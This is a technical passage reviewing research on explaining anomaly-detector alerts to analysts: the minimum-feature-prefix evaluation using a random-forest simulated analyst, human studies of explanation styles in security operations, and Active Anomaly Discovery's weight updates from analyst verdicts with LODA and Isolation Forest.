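Explanations were hard to evaluate partly because few public datasets had realistic anomalies, a shortage the group's own benchmarks had begun to fix. But a benchmark labels the anomalies without recording why they are anomalous, so there is no correct explanation to compare with. The minimum feature prefix (MFP) avoids this problem because it only counts the features an analyst has to see. Measuring it requires an analyst, though, and the group had thousands of benchmarks on subjects as different as abalone, concrete and the space shuttle.

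### A random forest as the analyst

The simulated analyst estimates how likely a point is to be nominal from whichever features are visible. If *S* is the set of visible features, its output for a point *x* is

*A(x, S)* = *P*(nominal | the values of *x* on *S*).

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every feature, so the group trained a separate classifier for every possible subset of features. It had found existing methods for handling missing features unreliable. It could instead have modelled the joint distribution of all the features and dropped the hidden ones, as it did with Gaussian mixtures, but such models tend to be much less accurate as classifiers. Each classifier is a regularised random forest of 500 decision trees, a variant that penalises features that add little to those already in use. A dataset with ten features has 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the seven datasets in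 the main experiment required more than 4,000 forests in total.

An explanation reveals features one at a time, and the analyst's probability that the point is nominal, updated after each feature, forms a certainty curve. Suppose this probability is 0.60 after the first feature, then 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The analyst detects the anomaly when the probability falls to a set threshold. Nobody knows how certain a real analyst would want to be, so the group averaged over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In this example, those thresholds require four, three and two features, which gives an average MFP of 3. If a different explanation began with the fourth feature and lowered the probability to 0.08 immediately, its MFP would be 1. On the abalone data, some curves fell gradually and others dropped almost to zero after a single feature.

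The simulated analyst is probably easier to convince than a person. Its forests are trained on the motherset, where anomalies can be nearly as common as nominal points, while a person who expects one real threat in a thousand cases would want much stronger evidence. The benchmarks also take their points from the motherset, and Siddiqui and colleagues mention no held-out data, so the forests may have been trained on the same labeled anomalies they evaluate.

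### The main experiment

The group used over 10,000 benchmarks from seven mothersets with 3 to 11 features. It fitted EGMM, the ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, to each benchmark. It then computed explanations for the true anomalies that EGMM ranked in the top 10%, because in practice an analyst would see only highly ranked points. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

The group compared the four methods from the previous section with a random baseline, the average of 100 random feature orders. They also calculated an upper limit on performance, using an oracle with access to the simulated analyst. For each number of features, the oracle finds the set that makes the analyst most suspicious. No SFE can do better than the oracle, because an SFE can only add to the features already shown, while the oracle can choose a completely different set at each step.

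All four methods beat the random order, often by a large margin. The following table compares the marginal methods with the oracle and the dropout methods.

| Motherset | Features | Marginal methods against the oracle | Marginal against dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3 | Close | Significantly better |
| Abalone | 7 | Close | Significantly better |
| Concrete | 8 | Clearly worse | No significant difference |
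| Yeast | 8 | Clearly worse | No significant difference |
| Shuttle | 9 | Close | Significantly better, by a wide margin |
| MAGIC telescope | 10 | Close | Significantly better |
| Wine | 11 | Clearly worse | No significant difference |

The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout. On the shuttle data they performed nearly as well as the oracle, while dropout was closer to random. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that dropout's unreliable first choices caused this difference.

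The sequential methods performed almost the same as the independent ones, except on the MAGIC data, where sequential marginal had a small but significant advantage over independent marginal. This is probably because features were rarely suspicious only in combination, as the employee's documents and hours were in the earlier example. On most of the mothersets the oracle's average MFP was close to one, so the simulated analyst usually needed only a single well-chosen feature.

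### Separating the explanation from the detector

The gap between the methods and the oracle on the concrete, yeast and wine data could have arisen because the methods chose features badly, because revealing features one at a time hurt their results, or because the detector flagged the anomalies for reasons that meant little to the analyst. For example, EGMM might flag a document thief mainly for working odd hours, when the clearer sign is the number of files copied to a removable drive. An explanation that accurately reflects the detector would then show the hours first, which would worsen its MFP.

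The group then replaced EGMM's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities and ran the methods again. Sequential marginal now performed almost exactly as well as the oracle on all but one motherset, so showing features one at a time did very little harm, and most of its earlier gap with the oracle came from the detector. This fits the benchmark study, in which detectors mostly failed on the yeast data and often failed on regression problems, which include concrete and wine.

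With this ideal detector, sequential marginal often beat independent marginal, sometimes significantly, and the marginal methods outperformed dropout more consistently. Considering features in combination may therefore produce better explanations once detectors improve. The experiment also shows that an explanation can score well on the MFP by following the analyst's judgement, even if it does not describe the detector, so a good score alone does not show that the explanation makes the detector transparent.

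### Network attacks that one feature gives away

For a test with more features, the group used network intrusion data from the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. It kept only the web traffic, about 620,000 connections, including about 4,000 attacks. Each connection had 41 features. Since 41 features have more than two trillion subsets, the group trained forests only for the roughly 7,500 subsets that came up during the test.

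EGMM ranked every attack very close to the top. Both marginal methods had an average MFP close to one, the lowest possible value, and the dropout methods did significantly worse.

It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to this result. Dropout did poorly, which shows that some features would not have revealed the attacks. But independent marginal, which sorts the features by how unusual each value is, did about as well as sequential marginal, so the attacks must have been fairly obvious to anyone who looked for extreme values. The test also used the 1999 intrusion dataset, which Dietterich and colleagues considered very easy. It is reasonable evidence for preferring marginal methods to dropout, but weak evidence that analysts could recognise modern attacks from a single feature.

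### What the journal version changed

In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Siddiqui and colleagues tested how well the branch-and-bound search and the simpler methods met the paper's formal objective. Examining 100 partial lists was nearly as good as a complete search. Sequential marginal did nearly as well as the search on five of the seven mothersets, but the search did clearly better on yeast and shuttle.

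On those same two mothersets, however, the simulated analyst needed significantly more features with the search's explanations than with the best simple method. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the search followed the detector's assessment of the point more closely and so amplified any disagreement between the detector and the analyst. Giving the search an ideal detector helped considerably, but sequential marginal usually still did slightly better, and on yeast the difference was significant. The objective itself is therefore probably an imperfect substitute for the MFP.

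The journal version also added two mothersets with more features, landsat (36 features, from satellite images) and particle (50 features, from particle physics). The group limited explanations on these to six features, because anomalies seldom depend on many interacting features and people cannot easily take in long lists. The search had 15 minutes per anomaly and found a provably optimal order for 31% of the landsat anomalies and 70% of the particle anomalies. Sequential marginal still did at least as well as the search on both mothersets.

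Sequential marginal also beat independent marginal on both datasets. In 2015 the group had seen this advantage with the ideal detector but left open whether it would appear on realistic benchmarks with an ordinary detector. The results on the larger datasets suggest that it can, although the paper's list of main observations reports little or no difference between the two methods.

Every experiment used EGMM as the detector and regularised random forests as the analyst model, and the group again left alternatives to both for future work. This limits the results, because a different classifier might identify anomalies from different features. The comparison with dropout is also specific to density estimates from Gaussian mixtures, and might have a different result for another detector.

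### Can a classifier stand in for an analyst?

A classifier trained on the answers avoids some of an analyst's main difficulties. It has had many labelled examples of the anomalies in question to learn from, while a security analyst may be facing an attack for the first time. Most importantly for this test, the simulated analyst is not subject to information overload, which SFEs are meant to prevent. However, it cannot take an analyst's usual next steps, such as checking an employee's job description or phoning a manager.

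The MFP is measured only on true anomalies, so an explanation method that made every flagged point look anomalous could score very well, even though analysts who relied on it would pursue more false alarms. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the missing task as exoneration, which means recognizing when further features are unlikely to raise more suspicion, so that the analyst can stop and dismiss the point. They think it would require new algorithms and new ways of testing them.

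They defend the simulated analyst on practical grounds: a human could replace it in principle, but nobody could run so many human experiments on so many benchmarks. This is a good argument for using the classifier to compare methods, because each method is tested with the same analyst. If the classifier needs fewer features than a person would, all the MFPs will be too low, but the methods may well be ranked correctly. The argument gives much less support to the absolute numbers, since an MFP of one doesn't mean that a person would recognise the anomaly from one feature.

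Siddiqui and colleagues also called for trials with people. They suggested either recruiting experts, who are hard to find, or inventing a domain that ordinary participants could learn quickly. An invented domain would be less realistic but would allow larger trials.

### Asking people for their opinions

Research on explainable AI still rarely includes trials with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a human evaluation, and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people. A keyword search will have missed some studies, but probably not enough to make such studies common.

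Research on anomalies has also often relied on other kinds of evidence. *Exathlon* (2020), a benchmark for anomalies in time series, scores explanations by computed measures such as length, consistency and accuracy. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts about suspicious activity on computers, such as a web server starting an unexpected program. As evidence that the explanations are useful, it offers a case study, feedback from peers and a description of what an analyst would notice.

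When researchers do consult people, they often ask which explanations they like. *PARs* (2023) asked 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work to rank six forms of explanation. Twenty-four preferred the paper's own format, a short rule that gives concrete information about the suspect feature. Its average rank was 1.4, compared with 3.8 for LIME and 4.1 for SHAP. The researchers told participants to assume that every explanation was accurate, so the ranking doesn't measure whether people could spot a wrong one.

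*Tiny but Trusted* (2026) took more care to avoid bias. Six volunteers rated explanations of anomalies in time series without knowing which of two models had produced them. Their criteria included whether the plot supported the explanation and whether the explanation made unsupported claims. The new model did better than the one it was built on. But the volunteers could see the correct answer, shaded red on the plot. Their ratings are useful evidence of accuracy, but not of whether the explanations would help someone who did not know where the anomaly was.

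*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of what working analysts need, surveyed 248 people in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, and interviewed 24. The interviewees mostly wanted a short summary, signs of compromise such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. They also wanted context, such as similar past incidents or the importance of the affected machine, to judge whether an alert made sense. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions while working through alerts.

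These answers give mixed support to SFEs. An SFE is short and starts with what is most unusual, which suits people in a hurry. But it contains only features the detector uses, and much of the context the analysts asked for isn't in the detector's data.

### Giving people fewer features

SFEs are based on the assumption that people decide better and faster when they see a few well-chosen features instead of all of them. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues tested a similar assumption. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified network events as harmless or as particular types of attack. Each participant judged four alerts with all the features visible, four with only the features an AI assistant had selected, and four where they could switch between the two views. The dashboard also showed historical statistics and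 SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of event, but did not recommend an answer.

| | All features | Selected features | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Participants' confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |

Showing people only selected features made them significantly more accurate and reduced the average time by 24%. Participants gave 45 correct answers out of 52, compared with 34 when they saw all the features. Each set of four alerts included one false alarm about which the AI was unsure. Nobody classified it correctly with all the features, but seven of the 13 participants did with the selection, which accounts for seven of the 11 extra correct answers. This result is encouraging because the Oregon State tests left out false alarms, but it depends on only two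 alerts, one in each set.

The gain disappeared when participants could switch between the two views. Some described the views as two versions of the assistant that disagreed on the difficult cases, and did not know which to follow. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. The result still matters for SFEs, because an analyst using an SFE can always ask for another feature and may eventually see all of the features.

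The assistant's selection also differed from an SFE because it appeared all at once, in groups of related features, and did not come from a detector's density. The assistant had learned which features to pick by imitating simulated investigations, because records of real analysts at work are scarce. Singh and colleagues trained software agents to investigate alerts by trial and error, then used the agents' choices as training data.

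They also tested the assistant on the simulated analysts, whose F1 score (a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms) rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. With the assistant's help, the simulated analysts considered extra features after choosing their own, while the people saw fewer features than before. Because the help differed, the study cannot show whether a simulated analyst predicts how a person will react.

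### Comparing styles of explanation

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of presenting an AI system's verdict to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, four with each style:

- Confidence displays showed how sure the system was.
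- Text rationales gave reasons in two or three sentences.
- Counterfactuals described what would have changed the verdict, such as an address not appearing on a list of known threats.
- The hybrid style showed the confidence first and revealed the reasons on request.

| Style | Correct | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 |
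| Text rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The hybrid and counterfactual styles led to significantly more correct answers than the other two styles, but did not differ significantly from each other. The hybrid style required less mental effort than the counterfactual style. Like an SFE, it shows a little at first and more if the analyst wants it, and analysts liked choosing how much detail they saw.

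The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations are better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary because the sample was small and the tasks were simulated. The paper presents the trust score as "trust calibration", meaning how well trust matches what the system deserves, but the score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A high score may mean only that participants trusted the system more.

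### When explanations raise trust too far

In the Rajhans study, novices sometimes accepted the text rationales uncritically, and trust in them varied more from person to person than trust in the other styles. Professionals tended to prefer explanations they could probe or change. Fluent text may be most persuasive to the people least able to check it, which is a concern now that language models write explanations for security analysts.

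Analysts surveyed by Rastogi and colleagues similarly said they would accept a less accurate system's output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That could be sensible if the explanation helps them catch the additional errors. But an explanation can seem relevant and still support a wrong verdict, and a survey of attitudes can't measure how often analysts would notice.

Too little trust is also a problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on filtering alerts, warns that when a tool gives no reasons, analysts may accept its decisions blindly or dismiss them. Explanations are supposed to help with both, but they take effort to read and check. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, conclude that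 explanations redistribute analysts' mental load rather than remove it.

Some of the more direct evidence on whether understanding a system helps people catch its mistakes comes from outside security. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that made large errors on some unusual apartments. In the third experiment, people who could see how the model worked were practically no better or worse at detecting the errors than people who could not. The researchers suggested that the extra information might make people less likely to notice that an apartment was unusual. They designed a fourth experiment to test whether pointing out the unusual features would help.

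An SFE points out unusual features, so it may avoid this problem. However, it gives the analyst only reasons for suspicion. For the employee who prints a lot for a harmless reason, it would list the page count first and might never reach anything that explains the printing. Rajhans recommends also showing evidence against a verdict, such as the absence of other suspicious activity, to give analysts a reason to hesitate. None of the four Oregon State methods looks for such evidence, and finding it would not improve their MFP scores.

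## Learning from the analyst's verdicts: Active Anomaly Discovery, 2016–2017

A detector that uses no labels produces a fixed ranking. If the top result is someone who prints a lot for harmless reasons, the next few are probably similar, and the analyst has to dismiss each one separately because a verdict on one doesn't change the ranking of the rest. Such false alarms can fill most of the list. Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues (2024) report in *Coniferest* that in one search of a sky survey, 68% of the outliers astronomers examined were spurious, with causes including measurement errors and passing satellites or planes.

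Better statistics cannot always solve this problem, because an outlier need not be an anomaly. In *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016), Das, Wong and colleagues proposed Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD), a method that uses the analyst's verdicts to learn which features matter.

### Asking about the top-ranked point

AAD needs a detector that is an ensemble, meaning that it combines the scores of many simpler detectors. The method works in a loop:

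1. Compute each point's anomaly score as a weighted sum of the ensemble members' scores, with equal weights at first.
2. Show the analyst the highest-scoring point that they have not yet judged.
3. Record the verdict, which is either "anomaly" or "nominal".
4. Adjust the weights to fit all the verdicts so far, and recompute every score.
5. Repeat until the analyst has used up a budget of *B* queries.

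The aim is to show the analyst as many true anomalies as possible within the budget, which Das and colleagues expected to be under 100 in most applications.

In ordinary active learning, an algorithm chooses examples for a person to label so that it can train a classifier that does well on new data. It often chooses the examples whose labels are hardest to predict. If one point has an 80% chance of being an anomaly and another has a 50% chance, this kind of active learning would choose the second, whereas AAD would choose the first because it is more likely to give the analyst a real anomaly.

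In practice the two aims may conflict less than this example suggests. Das, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, argue that the top-ranked points are usually also among the most uncertain, because anomalies are so rare that the boundary between them and the nominal points lies near the top of the list. Querying a top-ranked point often reveals an anomaly, and when it doesn't, the analyst's verdict still helps to locate the boundary.

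They treat the scores from the ensemble's members as coordinates. If most members give anomalies high scores, the anomalies lie roughly in the direction of equal weights. The best weights point in a slightly different direction, and this difference can cause many false alarms in a large dataset but should take only a few verdicts to correct. On most of the ten datasets they examined, the anomalies lay closer to the equal-weights direction than the nominal points did. Weather records were an exception, and they are hard for every detector.

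A good starting point also saves queries. If 30% of the points near the top are anomalies, an analyst needs nine queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% are anomalies, as in a random sample from many datasets, the analyst needs 299. Das and colleagues prove that adjusting the weights after each verdict never requires more labels than leaving them fixed, but the proof assumes a large part of what a user would want it to establish, namely that no adjustment moves the weights further from the best ones.

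### LODA as an ensemble

The 2016 version of AAD builds on LODA, one of the eight detectors in the benchmark study. Pevný (2016), in *Loda*, presented it as evidence that many very weak detectors can add up to a strong one. Each member of the ensemble works as follows:

1. Choose a random fraction 1/√*d* of the *d* features, which is ten features out of 100.
2. Draw a random multiplier for each chosen feature from a Gaussian distribution, and add up the multiplied features. This turns each point into a single number, called a random projection.
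3. Build a histogram of these numbers and use it to estimate the density *f*(*x*) at each point *x*.
4. Score the point by its surprise, −log *f*(*x*), which is high where the histogram is low.

LODA's anomaly score for a point is its average surprise over all the histograms. If *z* is the list of the point's surprises and *w* a list of equal weights, the score is the dot product *w* · *z*, the sum of each surprise times its weight.

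Because the projections are random, only some separate the anomalies well. AAD changes only *w* and leaves the projections and histograms fixed. For example, if the points that stand out in a histogram that depends mainly on page counts keep turning out to be harmless, AAD can reduce that histogram's weight. This gives the detector a form of feature selection, which is difficult without labels.

### How verdicts change the weights

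AAD is designed to place the known anomalies in the top part of the ranking and the known nominal points below it. A parameter *τ* (tau) sets what fraction of the ranking counts as the top. With *τ* = 0.03 and 2,000 points, the threshold *q* is the 60th-highest score.

The method then computes a hinge loss *ℓ* for each labelled point, which is zero if the point is on the correct side of the threshold and grows with its distance from the threshold if it is on the wrong side:

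- An anomaly that scores below *q* has a loss of *q* − *w* · *z*.
- A nominal point that scores *q* or more has a loss of *w* · *z* − *q*.

Let *H*A be the set of labelled anomalies and *H*N the set of labelled nominal points. After each verdict, AAD looks for the weights that minimise

(*C*A / |*H*A|) Σ *ℓ*(anomalies) + (1 / |*H*N|) Σ *ℓ*(nominal points) + ‖*w* − *w*₀‖² + *C*ξ Σ *ξ*ᵢⱼ.

The first two terms are the average losses for the two kinds of labelled point. Das and colleagues set *C*A to 100, so the method penalizes a known anomaly outside the top much more than a known nominal point inside it.

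The third term is the squared distance from the equal weights *w*₀. A few dozen verdicts fit many sets of weights, and this term favours those closest to the original detector, which was already fairly good. It also rules out the useless solution of setting every weight to zero.

The last term compares the labelled points in pairs. For every labelled anomaly *i* and labelled nominal point *j*, the method requires that

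*w* · *z*ᵢ + *ξ*ᵢⱼ ≥ *w* · *z*ⱼ, with *ξ*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The slack *ξ*ᵢⱼ is the amount by which the nominal point outscores the anomaly, if it does. Setting *C*ξ to 1,000 penalizes such reversals heavily. Just 30 labelled anomalies and 30 labelled nominal points already give 900 pairs to compare.

Until the analyst confirms an anomaly, AAD has no pairs of anomalous and normal points to compare, so it uses the point at the threshold in place of a confirmed anomaly. It can therefore learn from false alarms alone, while an ordinary classifier needs examples of both kinds to start.

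Finding the threshold and the weights together is a hard optimisation problem because each depends on the other. AAD calculates the threshold from the previous weights, holds it fixed while finding the new weights, then rescales the new weights so that their squares add up to one. The old threshold may no longer mark exactly the top 3% under the new weights, but this shortcut had worked reasonably well in the ranking method that the group took the hinge loss from. Each update took at most a few minutes.

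*Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, a 2019 astronomy paper, describes a simpler rule that changes the weights only when the expert calls a point nominal. AAD runs the optimisation after every verdict, but the effect is similar because a point confirmed as an anomaly while at the top of the list adds no loss. If later corrections would push that point below the threshold, its heavily weighted loss pulls the weights back.

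### A worked update

Suppose LODA has only three histograms. The first depends mainly on pages printed and the second on files copied to a removable drive. The third measures something equally unusual for all three employees at the top of the list. A surprise of 3 corresponds to a density of about 0.05. Each weight starts at 0.577, so that the squares of the three weights add up to one.

| Employee | Surprises | Score before | Score after |
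|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 1) | 2.31 | 1.64 |
| B | (2.5, 0, 1) | 2.02 | 1.47 |
| C | (0, 2, 1) | 1.73 | 2.04 |

The analyst looks at A, finds a heavy printer with a harmless reason, and answers "nominal". If the threshold is 2.02, A is above it and has a loss of 2.31 − 2.02 = 0.29. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to lower each weight in proportion to A's surprise on that histogram. A step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × (3, 0, 1) and gives

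(0.577, 0.577, 0.577) − (0.3, 0, 0.1) = (0.277, 0.577, 0.477).

The squares of these weights add up to 0.638. Dividing each weight by the square root of that sum, about 0.80, restores the weight vector to length 1 and gives new weights of about **(0.35, 0.72, 0.60)**. This example covers a single step and omits the comparison of pairs. The pull towards equal weights has no effect in this step because the weights started out equal.

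Employee C now ranks first, so the analyst next reviews someone who copied an unusual number of files. Under the original ranking, the analyst would have reviewed B, another heavy printer. AAD saves the analyst's time by using one verdict to move a group of similar cases down the list.

The same mechanism can also cause mistakes. B dropped without anyone looking at B's case, and would have dropped just as far if B were a thief who had printed the stolen documents. The analyst had said nothing about copied files, so the weight on them increased only because of the rescaling. If C also turns out to be harmless, the next update will lower that weight again.

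### The 2016 tests

Das and colleagues tested AAD on eight public datasets. Seven came from the UCI archive, which also supplied the group's benchmarks. They treated one or more classes as anomalies and used the labels to simulate the analyst. The 2017 study of Isolation Forest used the same eight datasets.

| Dataset | Points | Features | Anomalies | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,920 | 9 | 29 (1.5%) | 60 |
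| Thyroid | 3,251 | 21 | 73 (2.2%) | 60 |
| Cardiotocography | 1,700 | 22 | 45 (2.6%) | 60 |
| Yeast | 1,191 | 8 | 55 (4.6%) | 60 |
| Forest cover | 286,048 | 54 | 2,747 (1.0%) | 100 |
| KDD Cup 1999 | 63,009 | 91 | 2,416 (3.8%) | 100 |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 6 | 260 (2.3%) | 100 |
| Shuttle | 12,345 | 9 | 867 (7.0%) | 100 |

The measure of success was the number of true anomalies found after each query. This measure accounts for the time the analyst spends on false alarms while the detector is still learning, which the precision at the top of the final list does not.

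The group compared AAD with LODA without feedback and with three methods that also learn from labels:

- **SSAD** treats the verdicts as constraints on a boundary around the nominal data. The group tried it with two ways of choosing queries. One showed the top-ranked point, and the other, which SSAD's developers had found best, took account of both uncertainty and clusters.
- **AI2** combines an unsupervised ensemble with an ordinary classifier, and each of them suggests one of every two queries.
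- **ATGP** also tries to keep anomalies at the top of the ranking, but does not compare pairs of labelled points.

SSAD had an advantage because the group tried many settings and reported only the best results for each dataset. SSAD had to store a number for every pair of points, which would have meant about 82 billion numbers for the forest data, so the group tested it on samples of 2,000 points from the four largest datasets.

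AAD always found more anomalies than LODA did without feedback, and was consistently among the best methods. ATGP did worse than AAD on most datasets, which the group attributed to ATGP's lack of pairwise comparisons. AI2 beat AAD on the small sample of the forest data and towards the end of the budget on yeast. But on the full forest data, AI2 had difficulty finding its first anomalies and did poorly.

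The shuttle data left little room for improvement because nearly all the points LODA ranked highest were already anomalies. On the same data, SSAD unexpectedly found more anomalies when it chose queries by uncertainty and clusters than when it asked about its top-ranked points. Das and colleagues suspected that the shuttle anomalies form clusters, which this more elaborate strategy could exploit better than AAD could.

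These results show that verdicts can improve a ranking, but the tests were easier than many real applications. Anomalies made up between 1% and 7% of each dataset. If they made up only 0.01% and the detector was not much better than chance, the analyst might see none in 100 queries. AAD could still learn which false alarms to avoid, but the tests did not measure how much that would improve the ranking.

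### From histograms to trees

In 2017, Das and colleagues extended AAD to Isolation Forest, which had outperformed LODA in the benchmark study. An isolation tree splits the data into smaller and smaller regions, and each node of the tree corresponds to one region. The group gave every node in the forest its own 0/1 feature, which is 1 if the point passes through the node and 0 if it does not. The score is again a dot product,

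score(*x*) = *w* · *z*,

where *z* lists the 0/1 features and *w* gives one weight per node. If every weight is −1, the dot product is minus the number of nodes that the point passes through, which gives the same ranking as the original Isolation Forest.

(The paper's listing of the algorithm starts from equal positive weights. With 0/1 features, this would rank the points with the longest paths first, so the starting weights must be negative, or the features must be −1 instead of 1.)

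Suppose a tree isolates an employee who prints a lot after one cut. That employee passes through two nodes, the root and a leaf, and scores −2 on that tree, while a typical colleague might pass through six and score −6. If the analyst judges the employee nominal, the update makes both nodes' weights more negative. Lowering the root's weight doesn't change the ranking, because every point passes through it and loses the same amount. Lowering the leaf's weight affects only the points in that small region, which probably represent other employees who print a lot.

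This makes feedback more precise than with LODA, where every histogram contributes to the score of every point, but it also creates many more weights. Das and colleagues report that a forest of 100 trees typically has 4,000 to 7,000 leaves, and counting the internal nodes nearly doubles the number. The pull towards equal weights is essential because there are at most 100 verdicts to adjust them. In later experiments with a similar method, starting from random weights wasted many queries finding the first few anomalies.

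The trees never change, so if none of their random cuts separates the anomalies from nearby nominal points, no choice of weights will either.

Several other detectors fit the same framework with different fixed weights, including one based on the group's rare-pattern theory. Das and colleagues argue that no fixed weights will suit every application, because the best weights depend on what the analyst considers interesting.

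The 2017 version also simplified the loss. It compares each labelled point with the point at the threshold, *z*τ, instead of comparing all pairs of labelled points. The quantity to minimise becomes

(*C*A / |*H*A|) Σ *ℓ*(anomalies, *q*) + (1 / |*H*N|) Σ *ℓ*(nominal points, *q*)
+ (*C*ξ / |*H*A|) Σ *ℓ*(anomalies, *w* · *z*τ) + (*C*ξ / |*H*N|) Σ *ℓ*(nominal points, *w* · *z*τ)
+ ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²,

where the second entry in each bracket is the score that the point should be above or below. In the first line this is the fixed number *q* from the previous round. In the second line it is the score of the threshold point under the new weights, so it moves as the weights change. The simplification did not reduce accuracy, and it allowed the group to use gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps like the one in the worked example.

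The group used 100 trees and kept *τ* = 0.03 and *C*A = 100. It reduced *C*ξ from 1,000 to 0.001 because a very large value made the method concentrate on regions where it had already found anomalies instead of exploring others. The version that Kornilov and colleagues released for astronomers drops the *C*ξ terms and sets *C*A to 1 by default, so the exact settings may not matter much.

### Results with Isolation Forest

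Averaged over ten runs with different random trees, the forest version of AAD did no worse than the plain Isolation Forest on any of the eight datasets over 60 or 100 queries. On most datasets it found significantly more anomalies than both the plain forest and the LODA version of AAD, and sometimes twice as many as the plain forest.

Maps of the abalone and thyroid data showed that feedback led AAD to select fewer points for review from regions where the analyst had called outliers nominal and more from regions where the analyst had confirmed anomalies.

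In a further experiment, weighting only the leaves did slightly worse than weighting every node but kept most of the benefit. This is plausible because nodes near the root cover so many points that their weights can do little to separate anomalies from false alarms.

The time per update grew in proportion to the number of labelled points. On the thyroid data, the first update took less than a second, and an update with 100 labelled points took about 40 seconds. With this linear growth, the waits over 100 queries would total about 34 minutes. This would hardly matter to an analyst who spends several minutes on each case, but it would frustrate someone who can judge a case at a glance.

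Later tests qualify the claim that feedback never hurts. Das and colleagues repeated the yeast experiment with a related method, treating only one of the three anomalous classes as interesting at a time. For the class called POX, feedback helped at first, but the plain forest later overtook the method with feedback. Some of the POX anomalies formed a cluster, which the method found quickly. The rest were scattered among nominal points, so confirming one did little to reveal the others, and each "nominal" verdict lowered the scores of any anomalies nearby. Employee B in the worked example illustrates this problem.

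### An analyst who is never wrong

In both the 2016 and 2017 tests, the simulated analyst always gave the correct label. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) also used a perfect reviewer when it tested feedback on images of manufactured goods, and calls its results an upper bound because real reviewers are less reliable. They get tired, their standards drift, and they disagree with the official labels in ambiguous cases.

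A reviewer's mistakes probably do the most damage early on. The image method compares new images with stored patches from normal images, and one defective item wrongly called normal can add up to 784 patches to the store. That is a few per cent of a mature store of nearly 12,000 patches, but ten times the size of a new store of 78.

AAD has a similar weakness because it averages the losses. The first "nominal" verdict determines the whole nominal term, while the fiftieth contributes only one fiftieth of it. A wrong first verdict could therefore push a group of real anomalies down the list before the analyst has seen any of them. The pull towards equal weights limits the damage, but neither paper measures by how much.

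The opposite mistake may have a longer-lasting effect. If the analyst wrongly confirms an employee who prints a lot as an anomaly, the factor of 100 in the loss makes it harder for later verdicts to push similar employees down the ranking. An analyst who confirmed every doubtful case to be safe might keep seeing the false alarms that AAD was supposed to remove.

Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) point out in *SNAD* that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. A supernova specialist may overlook an oddity in a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star, that a Cepheid specialist would spot immediately. If the two took turns answering AAD's queries, they could give contradictory labels without either being careless.

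AAD shows the analyst whichever point has the highest score, however hard it is to judge, and accepts only "anomaly" or "nominal" as an answer. Letting the analyst answer "not sure" would be a simple improvement. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), a case study of security analysts looking for anomalous emails, describes a trade-off between asking about the cases the model would learn most from and asking about those people can judge confidently. It recommends that algorithms either predict which cases an expert can judge confidently or accept more than two answers, so that doubtful labels can be left out.

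Another option is to design the learning method to tolerate labeling errors. *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that inaccurate labels are common where accurate ones are hard to obtain, as in network security, and that existing methods for noisy labels do not handle the rarity of anomalies. With so few confirmed anomalies, one wrong label can be a large share of the total.

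### Kinds of anomaly not yet seen

AAD's objective is to find as many anomalies as possible, regardless of their kind. Suppose a dataset contains 60 nearly identical attacks near the top of the ranking and one new type of attack much further down. With a budget of 60 queries, AAD could achieve a perfect result by showing the analyst only the 60 similar attacks, even though the new one might be the most important.

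A related field, rare category detection, tries to find at least one example of every class in as few queries as possible. The analyst has to say which known class each queried point belongs to, or that it belongs to a new one. Das and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question partly because it is easier to answer. They acknowledged that always asking about the top-ranked point is short-sighted, and intended to look for strategies that plan further ahead.

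Zha, Lai and colleagues (2020) took up this problem in *Meta-AAD*, arguing that a lower-ranked point can be worth querying if the answer would help to find more anomalies later. Their system learns by trial and error, on datasets with known labels, whether to query a point. It considers six facts about the point, such as its original anomaly score and its distance from the nearest confirmed anomaly. During training, the system earns a reward of 1 for querying an anomaly and loses 0.1 for querying a nominal point. The expected immediate reward is therefore positive when the chance of an anomaly is above about 9%, but the system also takes later rewards into account.

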